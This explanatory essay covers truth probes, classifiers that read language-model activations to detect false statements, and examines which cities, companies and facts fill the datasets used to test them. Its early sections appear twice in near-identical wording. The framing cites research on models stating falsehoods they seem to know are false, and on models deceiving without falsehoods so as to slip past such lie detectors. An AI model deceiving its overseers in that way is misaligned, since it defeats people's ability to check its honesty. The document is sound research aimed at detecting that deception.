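# Well-Known Entities in the Datasets Used to Train and Test Truth Probes

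## What is a truth probe, and why does its choice of statements matter?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers run statements known to be true or false through the model, record the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes each statement, and train the classifier to tell the true statements from the false ones. Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe then classifies new statements correctly, the activations must contain some information that correlates with truth.

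Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models often produce false information that they appear to know is false, and that people cannot always check the output directly. Much of the interest in truth probes comes from this problem, because a probe would let people check the model's internal state instead. This is why truth probes are also called "lie detectors", as in Berger (2026), *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. Berger found that some models can reliably deceive without producing a falsehood, so even a perfect truth probe would not catch every deception.

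Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to study what the successive layers of a neural network do. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method from their work on image classifiers to Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who in 2023 trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested that approach and a rival one and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For instance, Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers broke down on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with cleaner datasets and more demanding tests, and later researchers have reused many of their sentences.

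### From a sentence to activations

One of Marks and Tegmark's examples is the false statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." The model first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This statement might have eight, counting the final full stop. The model assigns each token a list of numbers and revises the lists in a series of steps, called layers. These lists are the activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so eight tokens produce about a million numbers. A probe usually uses the 4,096 numbers from one token at one layer in this model.

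Each layer does two things. Its attention component brings in information from other tokens, and a component called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's list separately. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, the MLPs often do the work of retrieving facts. The layer adds both results to the list it received:

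activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is where most truth probes take their input.

The choice of token matters because the activations at each token in these models can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "Denver" can carry information about the city but not about the claim, because "Vietnam" comes later in the sentence. The activations at the final full stop can draw on the whole sentence, which is why researchers commonly read the final token.

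Marks and Tegmark based this choice on an experiment. They prompted LLaMA-2-13B, an earlier Meta model, to judge whether the statement that Chicago is in Canada was TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer shifted towards TRUE. The swap had a marked effect in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its punctuation, and at the end of the prompt, just before the model's answer. Marks and Tegmark placed their probes at the end of the statement because activations there influence the answer and seem to summarise the whole claim. Reading activations over the last word instead of the full stop sometimes gave worse results. For example, statements ending in "China" could cluster together whether they were true or false.

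A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it is trained on. Activations in early layers tend to reflect surface features of the text, and *How Context Shapes Truth (2026)* reports that probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset it compared.

### From activations to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A high total counts as "true" and a low one as "false". The weights define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the total measures how far the activation lies along it. Logistic regression, a standard way of finding the weights, adjusts them until the totals match the training labels as well as possible.

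A good score is harder to interpret when it comes from a more complicated classifier than a linear probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a check in which researchers assign labels at random and train the probe again. Any success on random labels must come from memorising the examples. The gap between scores on the real and random labels tends to be wider for linear probes than for non-linear ones.

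The difference-in-means probe is simpler still, because it needs no fitting procedure. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation of the true training statements and μ⁻ the mean activation of the false ones. The direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the score of a statement with activation x is its projection on that direction:

score(x) = θ · x

(Strictly, a projection would also divide by the length of θ, but this rescales every score equally and leaves their order alone.)

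For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1). Then θ = (3, 1). The average true statement scores 3×4 + 1×2 = 14 and the average false one scores 4, so a natural cut-off is halfway between them, at 9. If the Denver sentence has the activation (1, 3), it scores 6 and the probe classifies it as false.

Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. They argue that logistic regression finds the best dividing line between true and false statements, which can differ from the direction along which the model represents truth. If some other feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference. In the larger models, the two methods classified statements about equally well, but their directions could have quite different effects on the model. When the probes were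 trained on city statements, adding the difference-in-means direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B moved its verdicts on false translations 77% of the way to its verdicts on true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic-regression direction. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 55%.

The choice of statements matters because θ includes anything that differs on average between the true and false training statements and is reflected in the activations, whether or not it has to do with truth. If the true statements in a dataset were longer, and the activations reflected length, θ would point partly towards length. Other kinds of probe have the same weakness. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by detecting a feature that merely correlates with the intended one, and a high score does not show which of the two it detected.

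### Accuracy, AUROC and transfer

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe classifies correctly. On a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends on the cut-off, which may not suit new statements. If the toy probe above, with its cut-off at 9, gives two new true statements scores of 12 and 8 and two new false ones scores of 7 and 5, it misclassifies the true statement that scores 8. Its accuracy is then 75%, even though both true statements score above both false ones.

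AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. In the example it is 1.0, the maximum. A probe that finds nothing scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. A value near 0 means that the probe has picked up a systematic pattern but scores false statements above true ones almost every time.

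Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on other affirmative sentences. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. The probes began to handle negated sentences well only in the middle layers. Testing the layer-4 probe only on affirmative sentences would not have revealed this problem.

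Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent how closely "Beijing" and "China" are associated, regardless of what the sentence asserts about them, and that such a probe could be tracking this association strength. Association strength correlates with truth among affirmative city sentences, but inserting "not" reverses a sentence's truth without changing the association.

The usual remedy for this kind of mistake is to test transfer, which is a probe's performance on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. There is no particular reason for a quirk of one dataset to recur in another with a different topic and sentence structure. If a probe trained on the first still works on the second, truth, which both sets of labels have in common, explains its success better than the quirk does.

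Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well wording alone predicts the truth of Marks and Tegmark's statements by training classifiers on the text, without a language model. The classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". All the numbers lie between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so a sentence that starts with "ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. A score of 0.99 on those comparisons is therefore very little evidence that a probe detects truth. On the city statements, the classifiers did no better than chance.

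The transfer tests gave different results. Garg trained the wording classifier on number comparisons and tested it on translations such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." It scored 0.49, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.97 on the same task. After training on city statements and their negations, the wording classifier scored 0.50 on negated translations, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for the probes on the 13B and 70B models. These probes were clearly using information beyond the text of the statements.

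How well a probe transfers to other statements depends on the datasets. Ying and colleagues built true and false statements of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and found that probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every type, so the activations contained a direction that worked across these cases, but training on one kind of statement had not found it.

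I would not treat transfer as a single hurdle that a probe either clears or fails, then.

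## What is a truth probe, and why does its choice of statements matter?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers run statements known to be true or false through the model, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell the true statements from the false ones, without changing the model itself. If the classifier then sorts new statements correctly, the activations must contain some information that correlates with truth.

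Much of the interest in such probes comes from the need to detect false output. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) note in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models often produce false information which they seem to know is false, and that people cannot always check the output directly. A probe would offer another way to check, using the model's internal state. This is why truth probes are also called "lie detectors", as in Berger's (2026) *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. Berger found that some models can reliably deceive without producing a falsehood, so even a perfect truth probe would not catch every deception.

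Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probing in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what the successive layers of a neural network do. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method from their work on image classifiers to Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who in 2023 trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested that approach and a rival one in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, for instance, failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded in *The Geometry of Truth* with cleaner datasets and more demanding tests, and later researchers have reused their sentences.

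### From a sentence to activations

One of Marks and Tegmark's examples is the false statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." The model first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It assigns each token a list of numbers and revises the lists in a series of steps, called layers. These lists are the activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. If the statement has eight tokens, counting the final full stop, the model produces about a million numbers. A probe usually takes 4,096 of them, from one token at one layer.

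Each layer does two things. Its attention component brings in information from other tokens, and a component called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's list separately. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, the MLPs often do the work of retrieving facts. The layer adds both results to the list it received:

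activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is where truth probes usually take their input.

The choice of token matters because, in these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "Denver" can carry information about the city but not about the claim, since "Vietnam" comes later. The full stop comes last, so its activations can carry information about the whole sentence, which is why researchers commonly read the final token.

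Marks and Tegmark based this choice on an experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an earlier Meta model, a prompt asking whether the statement that Chicago is in Canada was TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. The swap had a marked effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its punctuation), and at the end of the prompt, where the answer was due. Activations at the end of the statement seem to summarise the whole claim, and they influence the answer, so Marks and Tegmark placed their probes there. Reading the last word instead of the full stop sometimes worked less well. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether they were true or false.

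A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it is trained on. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset in its comparison.

### From activations to a score

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A high total counts as "true" and a low one as "false". The weights define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the total measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Logistic regression, a standard way to find the weights, adjusts them until the totals match the training labels as well as possible.

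More complicated classifiers make a good score harder to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes a check in which researchers assign labels at random and train the probe again. Any success on random labels must come from memorising the examples. The gap between a probe's scores on the real and random labels tends to be wide for linear probes and narrow for non-linear ones.

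The difference-in-means probe is simpler still, because it needs no fitting procedure. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation of the true training statements and μ⁻ the mean activation of the false ones. The direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the score of a statement with activation x is its projection on that direction:

score(x) = θ · x

(Strictly, a projection would also divide by the length of θ, but this rescales every score equally and leaves their order alone.)

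Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 1). Then θ = (3, 1). The average true statement scores 3×4 + 1×2 = 14, the average false one scores 4, and a natural cut-off is halfway between, at 9. If the Denver sentence has the activation (1, 3), it scores 6 and the probe classifies it as false.

Marks and Tegmark, who call this a mass-mean probe, argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. If another feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference. In the larger models, the two methods classified statements about equally well, but their directions could affect the model quite differently. When the probes were trained on city statements, adding the difference-in-means direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations moved its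 true-or-false output on false translations 77% of the way to its output on true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic-regression direction. In the 70B model, the gap was much smaller, at 58% against 55%.

The choice of statements matters because, under this formula, θ includes any average difference between the true and false training statements that the activations reflect. If the true statements in a dataset are longer, for example, θ may point partly towards length. Other kinds of probe have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by detecting a feature that merely correlates with the intended one, and the score alone does not show which feature it detected.

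### Accuracy, AUROC and transfer

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe classifies correctly. On a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends on the cut-off, which may not suit new statements. Suppose the toy probe, with its cut-off at 9, scores two new true statements at 12 and 8 and two new false ones at 7 and 5. It misclassifies the true statement that scored 8, so its accuracy is 75%, even though both true statements score above both false ones.

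AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. In the example it is 1.0, the maximum. Guessing would give about 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements almost exactly the wrong way round, so it has picked up a systematic pattern that runs opposite to truth.

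Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on other affirmative sentences, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." The probes handled negated sentences well only in the middle layers. Testing the layer-4 probe only on affirmative sentences would have missed this failure.

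The reversal would make sense if, as Marks and Tegmark suggest, a model represents association strength, meaning how closely terms like "Beijing" and "China" go together regardless of the claim being made about them. Association strength correlates with truth in affirmative city sentences, but adding "not" reverses a sentence's truth value without changing the association.

Researchers usually guard against this kind of mistake by measuring transfer, which is a probe's performance on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. A quirk of one dataset is unlikely to recur in another with a different topic and sentence structure. If a probe trained on the first dataset still works on the second, truth is a better explanation of its success than the quirk.

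Garg (2026) measured this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on only the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. The classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". All the numbers lie between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so a sentence that starts with "ninety-eight is larger than" is almost certain to be true. A score of 0.99 on those comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a truth probe detects truth. On the city statements, the classifiers did no better than chance.

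The wording classifier trained on number comparisons scored 0.49 when Garg tested it on translations, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". The published truth probes had scored 0.97 on the same task. After training on city statements and their negations, the wording classifier scored 0.50 on negated translations, compared with 0.96 for the probe on the 13B model and 0.99 for the probe on the 70B model. The probes were clearly using more than surface wording.

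How well a probe transfers depends on the datasets. Ying and colleagues assembled true and false statements of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and found that probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the material together did well on every part of it, so there was a direction that covered all these cases, but training on one kind of statement had not found it.

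A transfer test can rule out an explanation for a probe's success only if that explanation applies to just one of the two datasets. Number words predict which comparisons are true but are irrelevant to the Spanish translations, so they cannot explain success on both. A property that both datasets share could still explain it.

### Familiar entities, familiar facts and widely believed claims

Familiarity, meaning how often an entity or a fact appeared in a model's training data, could be such a property. Familiar entities, familiar facts and widely believed claims are easy to confuse. Paris is a familiar entity because its name appears in many contexts. That Paris is in France is a familiar fact because many texts state or imply it. A widely believed claim is one that many people accept, though popular opinions also influence what appears in the training data.

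The three often coincide, but they can come apart. The entries below are rough judgements, not counts from any training set.

| Statement | Familiar entity? | Does the claim appear often in text? | Widely believed? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris covers about 105 square kilometres. | Yes | Much less often | Few people have a view | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes | Yes |
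| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | Yes | Yes | By many people | No |
| Zennor is in Cornwall. | Much less so | Rarely | Few people have a view | Yes |

The distinction matters because each confusion would lead to a different error. A probe that tracked common belief would misclassify a popular misconception about the Great Wall. One that worked only for familiar facts might fail on the area of Paris, even though the city is famous. One that worked only for familiar entities would have trouble with Zennor, a small village, even if the model had learned its location.

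Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe, but they did separate truth from the probability of the text. The correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85 for their affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigned a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, although "France" would make the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text also performed poorly as truth probes overall. These comparisons don't vary how familiar the entity is, because an improbable sentence can still be about a well-known city like Paris.

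Marks and Tegmark kept to well-known material, using only statements "whose factuality our models are very likely to understand", because they wanted to study how a model represents truth separately from how much it knows. If a model has no information about a village, a probe's failure on statements about that village is weak evidence about how the model represents truth in general. But this choice means that topic and grammar can change from one dataset to the next while every subject remains familiar. Success on all such datasets does not show how a probe would perform on subjects that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data.

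## Which cities, companies and facts are in the datasets?

How familiar the subjects are depends on how researchers chose them. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) needed sentences that were clearly true or false, covered several unrelated topics and drew on information in a model's training data. They found no such collection, so they built the True-False dataset, which has 6,084 sentences on six topics. Marks and Tegmark wrote their own statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers, and added others from earlier work.

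Two newer collections are useful for comparison. FLEED, by Ying and colleagues, is named after the initials of its five kinds of statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) introduced datasets about cities, medicines and word meanings that include invented names. Many of the places in these collections come from GeoNames, a free database of place names.

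| Dataset | Source and selection rule | Statements | Example and its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False, cities | SimpleMaps; no population rule given | 1,458 | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba. (true) |
| True-False, companies | Top 200 of the Forbes Global 2000 for 2022 | 1,200 | Exxon Mobil engages in the provision of banking and financial services. (false) |
| True-False, animals | National Geographic Kids | 1,008 | The llama has a diet of herbivore. (true) |
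| True-False, elements | PubChem's periodic table | 930 | Indium is in the Lanthanide group. (false) |
| True-False, inventions | Wikipedia's list of inventors | 876 | Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language. (true) |
| True-False, scientific facts | ChatGPT, on request for well-known facts | 612 | Ice sinks in water due to its higher density. (false) |
| Marks and Tegmark, cities | GeoNames; more than 500,000 people, plus three other rules | 1,496 | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) |
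| Marks and Tegmark, Spanish words | A list of common words | 354 | The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'. (true) |
| Marks and Tegmark, "larger than" | Number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine | 1,980 | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. (true) |
| CommonClaim, adapted | GPT-3; only claims on which human labellers agreed | 4,450 | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. (true) |
| CounterFact, adapted | Facts from earlier work on recall; complete sentences only | 31,960 | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. (true) |
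| FLEED, empirical | Gemini-3-Pro, on request for widely known facts | About 1,200 | Berlin is the capital of France. (false) |
| City Locations | GeoNames; 700 largest cities, 700 random ones above 30,000 people, and invented places | 7,252 | The city of Mâcon is located in France. (true) |

### From reference tables to sentences

For five of the six True-False topics, Azaria and Mitchell used a reference table with one row per subject. The row for hydrogen held its atomic number, symbol, usual state and a few other properties. A true sentence combined the subject's name with one of its properties, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false sentence, they took the same property from a random other row, and picked again if the two values matched. One false sentence gave hydrogen the atomic number 34, which belongs to selenium.

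Azaria and Mitchell got the scientific facts from ChatGPT rather than from a table. They asked it for "scientific facts that are well known to humans" and then for the opposite of each one. In one pair, the fact is that the sky is often cloudy when it is going to rain, and the opposite is that the sky is often clear. Two people checked the results, and 48 facts that at least one of them questioned were removed.

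Azaria and Mitchell therefore specifically requested familiar scientific facts. Their choice of reference tables often favored familiar entities too. They used only the first 200 of the 2,000 companies in Forbes's ranking of the world's largest public companies, with an average of six sentences per company. National Geographic Kids is a children's website, so it mostly covers animals that children like to read about. Azaria and Mitchell also suggested sports, celebrities and films as further topics, which would have favored well-known entities as well.

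The elements are a different case because the periodic table lists all of them, including both oxygen and dysprosium. Oxygen will have appeared far more often than dysprosium in a model's training data, but any chemistry textbook gives the symbol and atomic number of both.

Wikipedia's list of inventors is more mixed. It includes Grace Hopper, the American computer scientist, and Narinder Singh Kapany, a less famous pioneer of fibre optics. Fame can also affect the labels. The sentence crediting Hopper with COBOL is labelled "true", which follows the popular account more closely than the history, since a committee designed COBOL, drawing heavily on an earlier language of hers.

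### How 748 cities survived from a list of at least 130,000 places

Marks and Tegmark started with the GeoNames list of places with more than 1,000 inhabitants. They kept a city if it had more than 500,000 people, had a name that no other listed city shared, was in one of a set of "widely-recognized countries" and was not a city-state. Each remaining city has one true statement and one false one. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), which reuses these statements, reports 1,496 of them, so there are 748 cities.

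They are a very small part of the original list. According to GeoNames, the file holds about 130,000 places, including some smaller administrative centres. Datacore's *Populated Places* (2016), a United Nations catalogue entry for the same data, gives about 146,000. The share that survived is therefore

748 ÷ 130,000 ≈ 0.58%, or 748 ÷ 146,000 ≈ 0.51%

That is between one place in 170 and one in 200. The population rule accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The other rules removed some famous cities, including Singapore, because it is a city-state, and Hyderabad, because India and Pakistan each have a large city with that name.

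Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong country in each false statement at random, weighted by how often each country appeared in the true statements. If a tenth of the true statements ended in "China", about a tenth of the false ones would too, so a probe could not succeed by treating "China" as a sign of truth.

Marks and Tegmark wrote eight datasets themselves, using only three lists of subjects. Four datasets use the cities: one contains plain statements, one contains their negations, and two join pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". Two more use the Spanish words, and two use the number words.

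The joined statements show how much care went into features other than the choice of subject. A statement with "and" is true only if both halves are true. If half of all the individual statements were true, only a quarter of the joined ones would be. Marks and Tegmark therefore made each half true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, which gives

P(both halves true) = 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2

In the "or" statements, each half is true with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29), so half of the joined statements are again true. The joined statements have harder grammar than the plain city statements but use the same cities.

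The Spanish words came from a list of common vocabulary. Half received their correct translation and half received a random English word from the same dataset. Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted ambiguous statements. Each word appears with only one translation, right or wrong, whereas each city appears with both a right country and a wrong one.

The number statements use even fewer subjects. There are 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, all of them ordinary English words. Each can be compared with the other 44, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements. Marks and Tegmark chose this range to make their plots easier to read. LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, represented the gap between one and ten as much larger than the gap between fifty and sixty, so with a wider range the size of the numbers would have dominated the plots.

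### The same sentences in later papers

Later researchers have often reused these sentences. Marks and Tegmark tested probes on their own statements about cities and numbers, and on the 1,200 company statements, which they took from the project files of Levinstein and Herrmann, who had also used Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) describes experiments with sentences from all six True-False topics.

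Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), covered six topics by combining the two collections. *Quantized but Deceptive?* lists where each one came from:

| Topic | Statements | Original collection |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | Marks and Tegmark |
| Spanish words | 354 | Marks and Tegmark |
| Scientific facts | 561 | True-False |
| Inventors' home countries | 406 | True-False |
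| Element symbols | 186 | True-False |
| Classes of animals | 164 | True-False |

These come to 3,167 affirmative statements, of which the cities and Spanish words make up 58%. Some of the sentences state different facts from the True-False examples above, but their subjects come from the lists that Azaria and Mitchell chose. For instance, one sentence places Galileo in Italy instead of naming something he invented.

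*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) uses both the True-False dataset and a set covering these six topics in several grammatical forms. Four of the six topics come from True-False, so training a probe on one dataset and testing it on the other would change the grammar much more than the subjects. *Quantized but Deceptive?* also uses the six topics and adds versions that join two statements. *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts to 15 models.

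Reusing the same datasets makes papers easier to compare. If two teams test different probes on the same 1,496 sentences, their scores cannot differ because one team picked easier cities. But the papers cover a narrower range of subjects than their number suggests. Ten successful tests on the same 748 cities provide less evidence about how well probes work on statements about small towns than one test that includes some.

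People can download the company statements with their labels from Hugging Face's *Companies true false* page, and the full True-False dataset has been public since 2023. The training data of later models may therefore also include the test sentences and their labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cite this risk as a reason for making new datasets, since earlier work had found that some benchmarks may already be in models' training data.

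Newly written sentences can still be about familiar subjects, though. Ying and colleagues made most of FLEED, a 2026 dataset, with Google's Gemini-3-Pro. For the empirical statements, they asked the model for 300 simple, uncontroversial true claims at a time, drawn from varied fields, and told it to "focus on basic, widely-known facts". The examples in their prompt were that Paris is the capital of France, that the Earth orbits the Sun and that humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes.

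They then had Gemini make each claim false by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information, and filtered the results by hand. Two of the false claims are that people have 24 pairs of chromosomes and that Berlin is the capital of France. The true and false versions of the Berlin claim have different subjects, but both subjects are famous capitals.

The fictional statements concern a different kind of truth, but the published examples feature Frodo, Peter Pan, Marty McFly and Captain America, who are all better known than most real towns. The logical and ethical statements are harder to classify by familiarity. Neither "99 < 90" nor a description of someone giving correct information to a jury names a person or place. For these statements, the familiarity of an entity matters less than how often similar reasoning or judgements appear in a model's training data. FLEED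 therefore adds more than another list of famous names, although its empirical part stays close to the older datasets.

### Less familiar subjects

The datasets contain some subjects that most readers would not recognise. The largest source of these is CounterFact, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for research on how models recall facts and how to edit those facts. Marks and Tegmark kept only its complete sentences and included a true and a false version of each fact. One example is about Olaus Rudbeck, a 17th-century Swedish scholar, and another is about the official religion of the Malacca sultanate, a 15th-century Malay state.

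CounterFact supplies 31,960 statements, about two-thirds of the true and false statements in Marks and Tegmark's collection, so the collection covers more than world capitals and household names. But they trained their truth probes on the statements about cities or number words and used CounterFact only for testing.

An effect of familiarity is also hard to detect in CounterFact. Marks and Tegmark warn that the material they adapted from earlier work includes ambiguous, malformed or confusing sentences. If a probe did worse on CounterFact than on cities, the cause might be these sentences rather than obscure subjects. A probe might also do well because some of the answers are easy to guess. Someone who had never heard of Olaus Rudbeck could still suspect from the name that he was Scandinavian.

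Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's City Locations dataset, first released in 2025, allows a cleaner comparison of famous and less famous cities because both appear in the same sentence pattern. They took cities from GeoNames with at least 30,000 people, selected the 700 largest, and added 700 at random from the rest. At least 748 cities in the database have more than 500,000 people, so all of the 700 largest would pass Marks and Tegmark's population rule, but most of the random 700 would not. Mâcon, in eastern France, is only a little above the 30,000 minimum.

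The City Locations rule, which requires a population over 30,000, allows a much wider range of places than the previous dataset but still excludes most small ones. GeoNames lists about 25,000 places that have more than 15,000 people or are capitals. Fewer still have more than 30,000 people, so the rule excludes at least four-fifths of the 130,000 places on the longer list. A village like Zennor would not qualify for either dataset.

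City Locations also includes places that do not exist. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad broke real city names into overlapping three-letter pieces and counted how often each piece followed another. A program then built new names, choosing each next piece as often as it followed the previous one in real names. It produced 500 names, of which 310 had no match in GeoNames. Searching Google for each of the 310 ruled out more, including names within a letter or two of a real city, and left 219.

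Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made country names in a similar way, using two-letter pieces, and kept 138 of 250. They used the invented names in sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." There are 876 of these sentences and 876 negated versions, which together make up about a quarter of the dataset. Their correct label is neither true nor false, since there is no fact for a model to know. The dataset therefore includes subjects that are completely unfamiliar.

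The two companion datasets also depend less on fame. Word Definitions has 8,500 statements and starts from a random tenth of the words in an online dictionary, so it includes statements like "Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay". Medical Indications has 6,903 statements and starts from DrugBank, a database of medicines. Its statements cover drugs from zolpidem, a common sleeping pill, to PR-104, an experimental cancer drug that few people outside medicine would know.

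### Population and familiarity

Choosing cities by population is an indirect way of choosing cities that a model has read about. The practice extends beyond truth probes. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) describes a guessing game for language models that uses only the world's 40 most populous cities, on the grounds that every model would know enough about them.

Population is probably a safe guide to familiarity for the top 40 cities, but it is a weaker guide further down the list. Bengbu, in the Chinese province of Anhui, has well over 500,000 people, but English text seldom mentions it. Venice, Oxford and Geneva are far more familiar to English readers but are too small for Marks and Tegmark's dataset. Bhopal appears in their city statements, and many English texts mention it because of the 1984 gas disaster rather than its size.

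How often a city appears in a model's training data depends on the language of the data as well as the city's population. Bengbu would appear much more often in training data that is largely Chinese than in data that is largely English. Similarly, a place in the Forbes top 200 reflects a company's finances, not how well known it is, and some very large firms sell little to the public. SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, is in the dataset but is less well known to the public than many smaller companies.

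These examples make the datasets look somewhat less uniform than their selection rules suggest, but measuring the difference would require counting how often each subject appears in a model's training text. None of the papers that introduced these datasets reports such a count for its cities, companies or inventors. These counts are hard to make partly because, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, developers often keep the exact contents of their training data private.

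Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad came closest to a count when they checked their medical statements with wordfreq, a software package that records how common words are in large bodies of text such as Wikipedia and books. They removed any pair in which the name of the drug or disease never appeared there. This check is better evidence of exposure than a population figure because it is based on text. But it only sets a minimum, it covers drugs and diseases rather than cities, and the text is not the training data of any particular model.

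For now, the evidence that these datasets mostly contain familiar subjects comes from selection rules and examples. I think this evidence is strong for the largest companies, common Spanish words and FLEED's empirical facts, moderate for the cities, and weak for CounterFact.

### What the curators' reason justifies

Marks and Tegmark had a good reason to choose easy facts, since a probe's failure means little if the model hasn't learned the fact. Research on lying needs known facts even more, because a model that wrongly places a town in Niger may be mistaken rather than lying. *Localizing Lying in Llama* aims to study what a model intends to answer, separately from whether it knows the answer.

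Selecting famous subjects does not fully solve this problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that the labels describe what people know, which may differ from what a model has learned. Their example is the statement that Bissau is in Congo, which is false even if Bissau never appeared in a model's training data. Such a gap is unlikely for a national capital, but the argument applies well to smaller places.

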